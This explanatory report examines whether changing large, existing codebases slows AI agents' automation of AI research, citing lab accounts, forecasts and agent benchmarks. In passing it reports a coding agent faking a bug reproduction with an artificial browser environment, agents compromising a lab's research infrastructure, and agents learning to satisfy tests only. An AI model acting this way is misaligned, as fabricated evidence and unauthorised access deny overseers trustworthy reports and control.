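# Greenfield versus brownfield engineering as a bottleneck for automating AI research

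## What are greenfield and brownfield engineering, and what is the bottleneck claim?

Greenfield engineering means building a new software system, without existing code or the constraints that come with it. Brownfield engineering means changing an existing system while keeping whatever depends on it working. The distinction has entered debates about the future of AI because AI systems now do much of the programming at the companies that develop them. Some people expect those systems to struggle with the large, old and poorly documented software that AI research depends on. If they are right, AI will take longer to automate AI research than its record on new projects would lead one to expect.

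Both terms come from construction. A greenfield site is undeveloped land, often farmland, with no existing structures to work around. A brownfield site has been used before, and the builder may have to deal with contaminated soil first. In 2008, Hopkins and Jenkins applied "brownfield" to software projects where a new system must work alongside older ones that are still running.

Building a booking site for a dentist's first practice is greenfield work. The developer chooses the programming language and the database layout, and nobody depends on either yet. Adding a new sales tax to a ten-year-old online shop is brownfield work. Writing the tax rule may take an afternoon, but the warehouse prints its labels from the same order records, and an accountant's spreadsheet reads a nightly file in which the tax must stay in the ninth column. Nothing in the checkout code mentions the spreadsheet.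 The column position is a hidden constraint, which is a requirement that a change must respect but that nobody can see in the code near the change.

Writers on software define greenfield and brownfield work differently. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on freelance programming jobs, defines greenfield development as building from scratch instead of modifying an existing codebase. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) calls a system brownfield once its code no longer fully describes how it behaves, because some constraints are hidden in colleagues' memories, legacy services and other teams' expectations. The first definition is safer for weighing evidence, since Osmani's makes it nearly true by definition that brownfield work is hard.

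The order of the work differs too. On a new project, according to *Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a team can start with quick prototypes and make the rules more definite as it decides what it wants. The first task on an existing project is to separate what the system does from what the team believes it should do. For example, the shop's checkout may always have rounded prices down by mistake, and a supplier's invoices may now depend on that rounding.

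### Coding agents and how people measure them

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code, runs commands and reacts to the results over many steps. To handle the shop's new tax, an agent might search the code for "tax", edit one of the files it finds, run the shop's checks and read the error message. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a failed repair can guide the next attempt.

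The agent works in a repository, which stores a project's code and its history of changes. When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it becomes part of the project. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests that five leading agents wrote over six months, across more than 61,000 repositories.

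An agent usually checks its changes by running tests, which are small programs that exercise a piece of the software and compare the outcome with the expected one. Tests are one kind of verifier, meaning any check of whether an agent's work is right. An older program whose output the new one must match can serve as another. A verifier covers only what somebody thought to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that the agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it stood, because of thin test coverage, bad formatting or poor general quality. Much stronger agents have since replaced those of early 2025, but the distinction between working code and usable code is still needed. Code that passes the tests and is also good enough for a project's maintainers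 to accept is usually called "mergeable".

The most common measure of agents' overall progress is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each agent on the same tasks, fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 estimate was rough, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that its set of tasks cannot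 reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

Time horizons provide little direct evidence about brownfield work. METR measures them with self-contained tasks that have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so neither people nor agents need to know a project beforehand. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who had worked on the project for years might need much less time.

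An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems improving AI. The phrase goes back to the computer scientist I. J. Good. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, quotes him as writing in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would "unquestionably" set one off. More recently, Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gave a better than 60% chance that AI research and development with no human involvement happens by the end of 2028.

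There are signs that AI is already speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI, summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing the research, and it observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outside readers cannot check the finding about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

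### What "brownfield" bundles together

People who call a system brownfield tend to have several properties in mind at once, and each causes its own kind of trouble.

| Property | How it makes a change harder |
|---|---|
| Size | A change can affect more places than anyone can read in one sitting. |
| Age | The people who made the early decisions have left, and the code follows conventions that have gone out of use. |
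| Missing documentation | The reasons for odd-looking code survive only in memories and old conversations. |
| Private code | A model that learned programming from public code has never seen this system or the tools peculiar to it. |
| Weak tests | An agent can break something and get no signal that it has. |
| Costly mistakes | An error can charge customers wrongly or ruin an expensive computation, so people have to check each change slowly. |

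These properties often occur together, but not always. SQLite, a database program inside most mobile phones, dates from 2000 and has test code many times longer than the program itself. The Linux kernel is older and has tens of millions of lines of code, all public. A single company's software can vary just as much. Osmani describes shopping sites that look like one product to the customer but are maintained in parts by five or six departments, some with good tests and some without. The proposed remedy is a map of the code in three colors. In green areas, which have good tests and modern conventions, agents can work in a quick loop. In yellow areas, someone first writes tests that record what the code does now. Red areas hold things like billing, payroll and permissions, and work there goes ahead only if a person works alongside the agent at every step.

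The red areas have little to do with a system's age. A payroll system that went live last week can underpay people as badly as one from the 1990s. New projects can also lack documentation. Li and colleagues took 100 jobs, each worth at least $4,000, from the freelance site Upwork. Each job begins with a client's request that leaves out important requirements, and the agent has to ask for them before it writes any code. Osmani reports a view among some engineers that a project becomes brownfield as soon as an agent adds code whose individual decisions no person made. By that definition, even a week-old repository can be brownfield, with no code that anyone on the team fully understands.

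Some of the missing knowledge would be hard to write down. *Why software automation is hard*, an essay by a programmer with close to 15 years' experience, describes a module that people tried to change three times. Each attempt failed spectacularly, and the team learned to leave the module alone. Engineers there now avoid it out of habit, but an agent that reads the code sees only an obvious improvement that nobody has made.

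It matters which property causes the difficulty, because testing agents on old, public, well-tested repositories measures the effect of size and age but reveals little about the other four. An early forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), considered some of these properties separately. It started with an imagined agent that had mastered a set of short research-engineering tasks, and estimated how many more months of AI progress, at the 2024 pace, the agent would need before it could do all the coding at a leading lab. One step was to handle changes of more than 20,000 lines in codebases of more than 500,000 lines, with tests and clear instructions supplied. The next step removed the tests and gave only a vague description of the goal. Further steps added several interdependent codebases and then the lab's own specialized projects.

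Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a median of 3 months for the large codebases. For working without supplied feedback, Lifland gave 6 months and Jurkovic 3. A separate team from the forecasting company FutureSearch gave 11 months for the large codebases and 18.3 for working without feedback. These were guesses with very wide ranges, made before most of the relevant evidence existed. Still, none of the three forecasters expected the size of the code to take longer to overcome than the lack of feedback.

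### The claim in four premises

The worry is older than today's agents. When Epoch AI, a research institute, interviewed AI researchers in 2024 about automating their work, one possible obstacle to come up was that researchers need to be closely familiar with implementation details, as Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* records. In its present form the argument needs four premises:

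1. Much AI research work changes existing lab systems.
2. Agents do worse at changing existing systems than at building new ones.
3. The gap will last.
4. Labs cannot work around it.

The first premise is about how researchers spend their time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the work into six phases, from deciding what to study to communicating the results, and describes the goal of much of it as getting an improvement into one of the company's core models. Researchers also write evaluations and infrastructure, catch bugs during training, and integrate successful ideas into a core training run. That integration is brownfield work almost by definition, while a new evaluation might be a fresh program of a few hundred lines. If research consisted mostly of writing fresh programs, agents' weakness in old code would slow it very little. But OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest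 to automate to take up more and more of researchers' effort as agents speed up the others, so even a modest amount of such work could eventually limit the pace of research.

If the second premise is false, existing code would not be a reason AI research resists automation, and forecasts based on agents' greenfield results would not need correcting for it. Research might still resist automation for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or of good judgment about which experiments to run. The premise is also hard to test. People are slower in unfamiliar code too, so a low success rate on old systems does not by itself establish a gap. A test needs tasks of similar length and clarity, and a human standard to compare agents against. For a forecast about labs, the natural standard is an engineer who already knows the system, because the agent would take over that engineer's work.

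"Last" in the third premise has to mean long compared with the time agents need to master the rest of research. A gap that closed a few months after everything else would delay an intelligence explosion but change little else. The 2025 forecasters disagreed about the gap on substance as well as on numbers. Lifland and Jurkovic treated the size of codebase an agent can handle as a quantity that rises along a trend, much like the time horizon. Schwarz, writing for the FutureSearch team in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, answered that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 is a different kind of task from a small edit, and too far from what agents had done to extrapolate with much confidence. It might require new training methods and artificial examples of good changes that large, and FutureSearch expected a considerable delay in getting such examples to work.

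Without the fourth premise, the gap could be real and lasting, yet a lab could deal with it in a single round of preparation. It might add tests and write down what its engineers know, or keep people on the old code and give agents the rest. *Why software automation is hard* raises the more drastic possibility that fleets of agents will one day rewrite almost any software overnight, and a reader of the essay suggested training a model on one company's code, history and documents so that the knowledge is in the model itself. But the essay also says that even an agent that could keep learning on the job might need months to build up the context a capable engineer has, and would need help from the people who hold that context now.

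How well these remedies would work depends on which of the six properties causes the trouble. A lab can write missing tests and train a model on private code, but it has no comparable way to reduce the time and money lost to a mistake in a long, expensive training run.

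## What does AI research infrastructure look like inside a lab?

Research infrastructure is the software a lab uses to prepare data, to train, evaluate and serve models, and to run experiments. The bottleneck claim's premise is that much AI research involves changing this software. Leading labs keep most of it private, so outsiders have to judge the premise from one former employee's long essay, a few company posts and two small interview studies.

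### Following an idea through the systems

Suppose a researcher wants to try sparse attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word in a text to the words before it. Sparse attention uses only some of those earlier words, which saves computation. Trying it is ordinary research work. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), the full account of Epoch AI's interviews that year, quotes a researcher who spent at least a month on different versions of sparse attention.

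A colleague wants to train on a data mixture with more mathematics. If both ideas succeed and go into the lab's main model, they require changes in different places.

| System | What it does | Change for sparse attention | Change for the new data mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Collects and filters text and turns it into numbers | None | New proportions, perhaps new filters |
| Training code | Defines the model and adjusts it to the data | New attention code, including fast routines for the chips | Usually none |
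| Cluster scheduler | Decides which chips run which job | New job settings | New job settings |
| Checkpoints | Save the state of a partly trained model | Perhaps a new format | None |
| Evaluation | Tests what the model can do | None, if the test code can run the new model | Perhaps a new mathematics test |
| Serving | Runs the finished model for users | New attention code that matches the training code | None |

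At first, neither researcher needs to touch most of these systems. The one working on sparse attention can copy some model code into an empty folder and train a small model on one machine. At full size, thousands of chips share the work, and the new code has to fit the way the lab splits a model among them. Chips fail during long runs, so the run must be able to restart from its latest checkpoint. The serving code must also compute attention exactly as the training code did. A small mismatch may make the model's answers slightly worse without producing an error message, and reading the training code would not reveal it.

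Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in June 2025 after about a year, described the same progression in his July 2025 essay *Reflections on OpenAI*. Most ideas start as small experiments, and the promising ones go into a bigger run. He wrote that a big run "almost looks like giant distributed systems engineering", with odd edge cases that people have to debug as they come up. So as an idea succeeds, more of the remaining work on it is brownfield.

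Even researchers who write only new code can depend heavily on shared services. In July 2026, after agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service that supplies containers for training. Containers are isolated environments where a model can run code as it learns. OpenAI restored the service with significant new restrictions, which forced many teams to change their workflows. While they did so, the computing power used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, fell sharply. A two-week pause in some of that training probably accounts for part of the fall.

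### How large, old and undocumented is the code?

OpenAI keeps its code in what French-Owen calls a "giant monorepo", a single repository that holds many projects. Most of it is Python, with a growing number of services in Rust and a few in Go. He gives no line count. Meta (2022), which also uses a monorepo, explained that this structure makes dependencies between projects simpler to manage and lets engineers make broad changes quickly. Meta's repository outgrew every public source control system (software that records changes to code), so the company built its own, called Sapling. But the repository serves the whole company, so we can infer little about Meta's AI research code from its size.

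Anthropic also replaced its source control with an in-house system, but for a different reason. The number of changes its staff merged each day had grown more than tenfold, and source control had become the company's biggest development bottleneck. Code that changes this quickly is hard to document because a description can be out of date soon after someone writes it.

Age is the weakest part of the case for calling lab codebases brownfield. OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, and much of their code must be younger than the companies. But conventions can become entrenched quickly. French-Owen reports that OpenAI had structured a lot of its codebase around chat messages and conversations since ChatGPT took off, less than three years before he wrote. He thought it would be risky for engineers to ignore those structures.

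There is better evidence that many engineers did not know the code well. OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during French-Owen's year there, and by the end he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. The company enforced no general style guide, and its code ranged from libraries by engineers with ten years at Google to throwaway notebooks by people fresh from their PhDs. Several teams also held office hours for researchers who could not get their experiments to work, which suggests that the documentation was not enough. (Attendance has fallen in 2026 as researchers take such problems to agents.) This complicates the comparison between agents and an engineer who already knows the system, because in 2025 many of OpenAI's engineers were still learning it.

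The tests were also slow. French-Owen recalls that some took around 30 minutes on GPUs, the chips that train models, even when they ran in parallel. An agent that needed 20 rounds of such tests to get a change right would spend ten hours waiting. The automatic checks on the main version of the code also broke more often than he would have expected. He adds that internal teams at OpenAI were working hard to fix these problems, so the code may have improved since.

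Some of the software appears in public code, so models trained on that code have learned about it. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, has collected what OpenAI has disclosed about its tools, which include three open-source projects: Spark for preparing data, Kubernetes for running large clusters, and Ray for training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. How OpenAI connects them is private, as are the tools it builds for itself. French-Owen noticed a strong preference for building in-house, including OpenAI's own version of TAO, a data store that Meta designed.

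This section relies heavily on French-Owen's essay because few accounts like it exist. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Reflections on OpenAI*, said much of its detail about the company's culture was new to him. But French-Owen worked on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a product. His worst example, a backend server that had become "a bit of a dumping ground", is product software, and what he wrote about training models is brief and general. He shows that a leading lab can have a large, untidy codebase within a few years of its first hit product, but not that its code for training models was in the same condition.

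### Where research work meets existing systems

The share of research that involves such code depends on how researchers spend their time. The six phases into which OpenAI divides research come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O*NET is a database of about 1,000 US jobs and the tasks each one involves. Economists use it to study automation, but its entries are too vague to show what AI researchers do. For example, one task it lists for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do.

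Epoch AI compiled more than sixty narrower tasks from published work and brainstorming. Its staff split a task when they thought AI might automate two parts of it at very different times. They rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the work with little or no human involvement, but describe these ratings as quite subjective. The phases allow a rough sorting of the tasks by whether they involve existing code, though Epoch AI did not sort them this way.

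| Phase | What it covers | Involvement of existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Little |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Some: a specification has to fit the current code |
| Build | Code and datasets | Mixed: new prototypes, and changes to shared code |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Nearly all of it |
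| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Some: new scripts that read existing logs and results |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Little |

Epoch AI divides "run" into monitoring runs in progress, keeping large clusters healthy, and keeping model serving reliable. All three involve work on existing systems, though monitoring a run requires no code changes. Brownfield engineering becomes difficult when something goes wrong and someone has to repair a system that others are using.

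The premise depends most on the "build" phase, but the available figures for that phase are too coarse to test it. When OpenAI classified its agents' work by these phases, it put research code and infrastructure code in one category, which would include both a ten-line notebook and a change to the main training system.

Owen's interviews from 2024 are older, but he draws the distinction more sharply. He spoke to eight researchers and engineers, three of whom worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs. From their descriptions, he distinguished prototype engineering, which produces the first working version of an experiment, from performance engineering, which improves something measurable, such as speed, in an existing implementation. Prototypes were more likely to involve substantial new code, while performance engineering tended to mean "modifying an existing mature codebase".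 One participant described investigating a strange result in a big model by opening an empty notebook and building the simplest example that would reproduce it.

Owen classed prototype engineering as easier to automate and performance engineering as unclear, so researchers already expected a version of the greenfield–brownfield gap two years ago. But they were thinking about the AI of 2024, and their doubts about performance engineering concerned reasoning and reliability more than working with old code.

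The amount of existing infrastructure researchers dealt with also depended on their job. Those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task. One participant who worked on larger experiments painstakingly tracked training jobs in a spreadsheet and had to consult the scheduler's documentation to submit them. Another said much of the work was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical research paper would never mention.

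Debugging also makes it harder to separate greenfield from brownfield work. One participant estimated that it takes around 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails to work. By that count, even a new experiment soon becomes work on existing code. But the code is small and the person changing it wrote it, so the work is much easier than brownfield work in a shared system, and it would be misleading to count the two together.

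### How much research can avoid the shared code?

People who doubt the premise can point out that labs often build software from scratch. French-Owen's team of about 17 people built Codex in seven weeks from the first line of code, after three or four prototypes had circulated inside the company. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes another OpenAI team that spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand, which the team estimated was a tenth of the usual time. Labs can also replace central systems quickly. Anthropic moved to new source control in five months.

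Codex relied on old code more than its seven-week timeline suggests. French-Owen credits OpenAI's existing infrastructure and reinforcement learning teams, among others, with making it possible. The night before the launch, five people stayed up until 4 a.m. trying to deploy the company's main backend, which Codex needed. Codex and Lopopolo's project were also both products, and a lab can launch a product without changing the code that trains its main model.

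Engineers can also avoid shared code by writing their own version and leaving the original in place. At OpenAI, whichever team did the work usually made the technical decisions, and French-Owen came across about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues. Writing another library must often have seemed easier than adapting one that other teams relied on. Agents could write these duplicates faster, but each one adds code that later engineers have to understand.

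A stronger objection comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine that AI had fully automated their companies. They said that coding time usually limits small experiments, but most saw the time experiments take to run as the main limit on overall progress. Researchers also remove most bugs at small scale before a large run. If that is still true, agents that are good only at fresh code could speed up the part of research that coding time limits most, and their weakness in old systems would matter less where researchers are waiting for chips anyway.

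This works only to the extent that small experiments predict the results of large ones. One of the five interviewees warned that some methods fail in small models but succeed in big ones, and gave training on human feedback as a possible example, since it works with GPT-3 but may not improve GPT-2. A lab has to test such methods at scale, in the systems it uses for large experiments. Another interviewee, asked what a large AI workforce could add, expected well-documented code with unit tests and a log of why people had run each experiment. That suggests these were often missing in 2024, but the evidence is weak because the sample was small and came entirely from Forethought's professional networks.

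None of these sources measured how researchers divide their hours between new and existing code, though Owen proposed recording their screens to find out. How much of the work is brownfield also depends on what one counts. Suppose a team spends two days testing each of 50 ideas in fresh code, then 25 days building the best one into the lab's training and serving systems. Only one idea in 50 leads to brownfield work, and that work takes 20% of the team's time, but the lab's main model does not improve until it is done. The premise is therefore doubtful for most experiments and unproven for most hours. It is much more plausible for the last stage, where an improvement like sparse attention has to work inside systems that other people already depend on.

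## Why might changing an existing system be harder for an agent?

An agent changing an existing system can miss relevant code, break an unwritten rule, or rely on checks that fail to catch its mistake. Two jobs that a lab might give an agent illustrate how this differs from new work.

In the first job, the agent changes how a training system saves and restores checkpoints. Each chip in a large run saves its own part of the model. *Universal Checkpointing* (2024) points out that the usual way of saving these parts assumes the run will resume with the same split. The lab wants to drop that assumption so that a run can restart on fewer chips while broken ones are being repaired.

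In the second job, the agent writes a new evaluation tool that gives a model 500 mathematics questions and reports how many the model answers correctly.

### Finding the code and keeping it in view

To write the evaluation tool, the agent needs to find out how to call the model and where to put the results. The checkpoint job starts with a longer search. Searching for "checkpoint" finds the code that writes and reads the files, but it may miss the data loader, which keeps its own record of the run's position in the training text, or the script that converts a finished checkpoint for serving. If the agent changes the file format and never finds that script, training will work but serving will fail weeks later.

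Agents such as Claude Code and Codex search mostly by keyword, and *LARGER* (2026) reports that this often misses code that is connected to the task but worded differently. Agents can also find the right file but miss the function they need. *RepoNav* (2026) found that this accounted for 44% to 58% of the cases in which agents failed to identify the function. *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran et al., 2026) reports that agents use half their budget locating a fault before they edit anything.

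A second problem is that the agent's earlier reading can make its later work less accurate. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and everything the agent reads usually stays there. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026) notes that models become less accurate as the context grows and as irrelevant material enters it. In Ansible, an open-source automation tool, the test folder held 3,270 files and the main library 532, so an agent that began in the tests would read a lot of code that looks relevant but isn't. In the checkpoint job, an agent might read early on that each chip counts its own steps, read 40 more files, and then write code that assumes a single shared count.

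Better search may not help much, though. In *AI Can Find the Code. It Didn't Know How the System Worked*, Wespiser describes using an agent to add a small warning panel to a company repository with thousands of contributors and about two decades of history. The agent put its fixes in the correct place but misunderstood how the application worked. Wespiser then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 21 past bugs from Jenkins, an open-source project with 2 million lines of code. The model fixed 12 when given only the bug report and 13 when also told exactly which files to change. One task it failed was to stop people deleting a build that was still running. It added a check to one command, but the check belonged in the delete function, which every command uses. The sample is small and the model is no longer among the best, but finding the files was clearly not what held it back.

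### Hidden constraints

To resume a run properly, a checkpoint must contain the model, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter, and the run's place in both the learning rate schedule and the data. Suppose the agent handles the model and the averages correctly, but each chip has recorded its place in the data as a count of its own batches. If the run resumes on fewer chips, the same count refers to a different place in the text, so the run repeats some passages and skips others without reporting an error. Whoever wrote the data loader knew that the count was valid only for a fixed number of chips, but had no reason to mention it in the checkpoint code.

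Real training software has faults of this kind. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check whether training is working correctly. When applied to five recent models on three open-source training frameworks, the system found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent, meaning the run continued without an error. Five of the 61, all silent, concerned runs that resumed in a different state from the one they had saved. In one case, the training algorithm lost count of its steps after a restart. The resumed run's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. Many teams maintain these frameworks, so the findings suggest that checkpoint code is hard for anyone to get right. They do not show that agents are worse at it than people.

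Meta (2026) reports first-hand that agents failed on constraints like these in a data pipeline of more than 4,100 files. Adding one data field there means changing six subsystems that have to stay in sync. Two configuration modes use different names for the same operation, and swapping the names produces wrong output with no error. Dozens of values labeled "deprecated" have to stay because stored data still depends on them. Without this knowledge, agents often wrote code that compiled but was "subtly wrong".

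Agents can also miss rules when they move old code to a new system. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), the agent carried over rules written as explicit validations but missed rules that depended on optional parameters or configuration values. One of the missed rules prevented users from deleting certain codes, and the old program loaded part of the list of protected codes from a database at startup.

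An agent's change may cause problems that don't appear until someone builds on it. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that fixed a small open-source library well enough to pass the current tests but skipped a change that the whole module needed. The project's later code relied on the missing change, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on an unrelated task.

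Documentation only helps if it is current. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), agents worked on projects whose instruction files contradicted the code. Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests failed after 17 of those 20. Claude Code never rewrote working code to match the file.

The evaluation tool also has hidden constraints. For example, if it formats questions differently from the conversations the model trained on, the score may come out too low. But the tool has fewer such constraints, a researcher can notice a problem by reading a few answers, and no other team's work depends on the tool yet.

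### Private interfaces

Models learn from public code, which does not include a lab's in-house libraries. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) argues that a model may call a private library incorrectly or combine its functions wrongly even when it can read the documentation. *Learning from Execution* (2026) attributes these mistakes to models starting from scratch with the library each time, and proposes having them learn from the errors they get when they run code.

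Knowledge of public code can also mislead an agent. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes an agent repairing a project that used old versions of Django, a popular web framework. The agent assumed that a newer setting was available, searched for evidence of it, and ignored the installed versions.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had a similar experience with training code. In October 2025 he had just written nanochat, a compact repository for training a small chatbot, and said that agents were "net unhelpful" on it (Willison, 2025). The interview excerpt in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* gives one reason. Eight chips have to combine their results at every training step, and most people use a standard PyTorch component for this. Karpathy had written his own routine, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard component. Nanochat was only about a month old, but it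 had unusual conventions, and these caused the trouble. A new project can have such conventions as easily as an old one, and a lab's checkpoint code is likely to have many.

### Weak or slow checks, and training that rewards good ones

An agent that can tell it has made a mistake can often fix it. In the checkpoint job, the obvious test is to train a small model for a few minutes, stop it, restart it on fewer chips, and see whether the loss keeps falling. But the loss can fall even when something is badly wrong. Wen and colleagues found a framework that loaded some of the tables of numbers in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model with rows and columns swapped. The tables were square, so checking their dimensions didn't reveal the error. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it still fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training.

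Tests for ordinary software also have gaps. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), 221 of 644 agent repairs that passed the functional tests broke a requirement taken from code review.

If there is no test at all, an agent may produce false evidence of success. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes asking Codex in mid-2025 to find which change had introduced a bug in some untested interface code. After several wrong answers, Codex made a convincing video in which the feature worked before a certain change and failed after it. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, it turned out that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result. (Codex's next answer was correct, and Luu still considered the whole exercise a large time saver.)

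Changes to an existing system can also be slow to check. Some faults appear only with the full model or after many steps, so the agent gets few attempts, and each one occupies expensive chips. Wen and colleagues cite a study of one production platform where training failures escalated to specialists took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose. By contrast, the evaluation tool runs in minutes on one machine, and the agent can test the scoring on a few questions with known answers.

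The way labs train agents may widen the difference. Reinforcement learning needs an automatic score for each attempt. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, summarizes Karpathy's view that this is why AI improves fastest at tasks whose results can be checked reliably. A change that might corrupt a training run three weeks later provides no usable score. An agent trained mostly on tasks with tests may also learn to do only what makes the tests pass, as the agent did in the library whose later tests failed. However, fixing a bug in a well-tested public repository is brownfield work with an automatic score, and labs can train on as much of it as they like. So this mechanism should hurt agents' performance on poorly tested systems, whether old or new.

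### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of respecting each hidden constraint, independently of the others. Its chance of respecting all *n* constraints is then 0.95 to the power *n*, which is 77% for 5 constraints and 36% for 20.

Now suppose tests expose 80% of the agent's misses, and the agent repairs those without breaking anything else. The chance that any one constraint stays broken falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of getting all 20 right rises to 0.99^20, or about 82%.

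| Hidden constraints | All right, no tests | All right, tests expose 20% of misses | All right, tests expose 80% of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 82% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 44% | 82% |

Without tests, an agent would have to satisfy each of 20 constraints 99.5% of the time to satisfy all of them in 90% of attempts.

Experiments suggest that failures are not independent. In *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), agents fixed bugs while following about eight stated rules per task, such as which files to change and which tests to run. The best system, using Claude Opus 4.8, followed 70.1% of the rules. If failures were independent, it would have followed every rule in about 6% of tasks, but it did so in 19.0%. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of models had to work out which wires to cut. They succeeded 79% of the time with one cut. If failures were independent, they would have succeeded 31%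 of the time with five, but they succeeded 52% of the time, because a team that had found a way to make the first cut could use it again.

The likely reason is that failures cluster. An agent that understands the checkpoint code will probably respect most of its constraints, while one that misunderstands it will break several at once. Suppose an agent respects every constraint in half of its tasks, and respects each one with probability 0.9 in the other half. The average is still 0.95, but the agent respects all 20 constraints in 56% of tasks instead of 36%.

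Other effects make the arithmetic too optimistic. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) found that models from 2024 and early 2025 followed each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grew. When *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models 80 rules for one short essay, almost no essay followed them all. The models could read these rules, and hidden ones should be harder to follow.

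The 80% figure for tests is also generous. Hidden constraints often go unrecorded, so the tests may miss the same things as the agent. A second attempt may not help either. Wespiser reran the 21 Jenkins bugs with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. Sonnet had failed on nine, and Opus failed on eight, all among Sonnet's nine. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect only three or four to overlap.

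Nobody knows how many hidden constraints a typical change at a lab involves. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) collected 1,787 design constraints for 495 issues from code reviews in six public repositories, or about 3.6 per issue. By that count, 20 is pessimistic for an ordinary bug fix. But reviewers mention only the constraints they notice, and a checkpoint change affects several systems at once, so it may involve more.

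### An experiment with architectural rules

The most careful test of what added requirements do to agents involved new code. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, had agents write the backend, or server software, for a small publishing site with articles, comments and user profiles. The required behavior was always the same, and so were the 291 automatic checks of it. What varied was the number of rules about how to build the software:

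- organize the code in four layers, each depending only on the one below
- store the data in a particular database, either PostgreSQL or SQLite
- access the database through a particular library

The agents worked with eight web frameworks under ten combinations of rules, from no rules to all three, for a total of 80 tasks. The experimenters ran some models on only 16 of these to save money. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times.

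Eight combinations of model and agent software passed more than half of the checks when there were no extra rules. With all three rules, their average pass rate fell by 30 percentage points, from about 78% to 49%. (*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports a drop of 27 points.) The database rule lowered the pass rate most, by 19 points for PostgreSQL and 14 for SQLite. The four layers lowered it by 9 points and the library by about 1.

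The details of this result suggest that the added rules gave agents more work, rather than that agents lost track of constraints as they accumulated. Dente and colleagues examined the failed runs of two models and found that very few had broken a rule. In about 71% of the failed runs, the server started but behaved incorrectly, often because of faulty database queries. Without the database rule, an agent could presumably keep the articles in memory, so the rule added work as well as limiting the agent's choices. Agents also processed about three times as much text per run under all three rules as under none. The experiment therefore shows that extra requirements make new backends harder to write. It provides less evidence about whether agents forget requirements, and none about requirements they cannot see.

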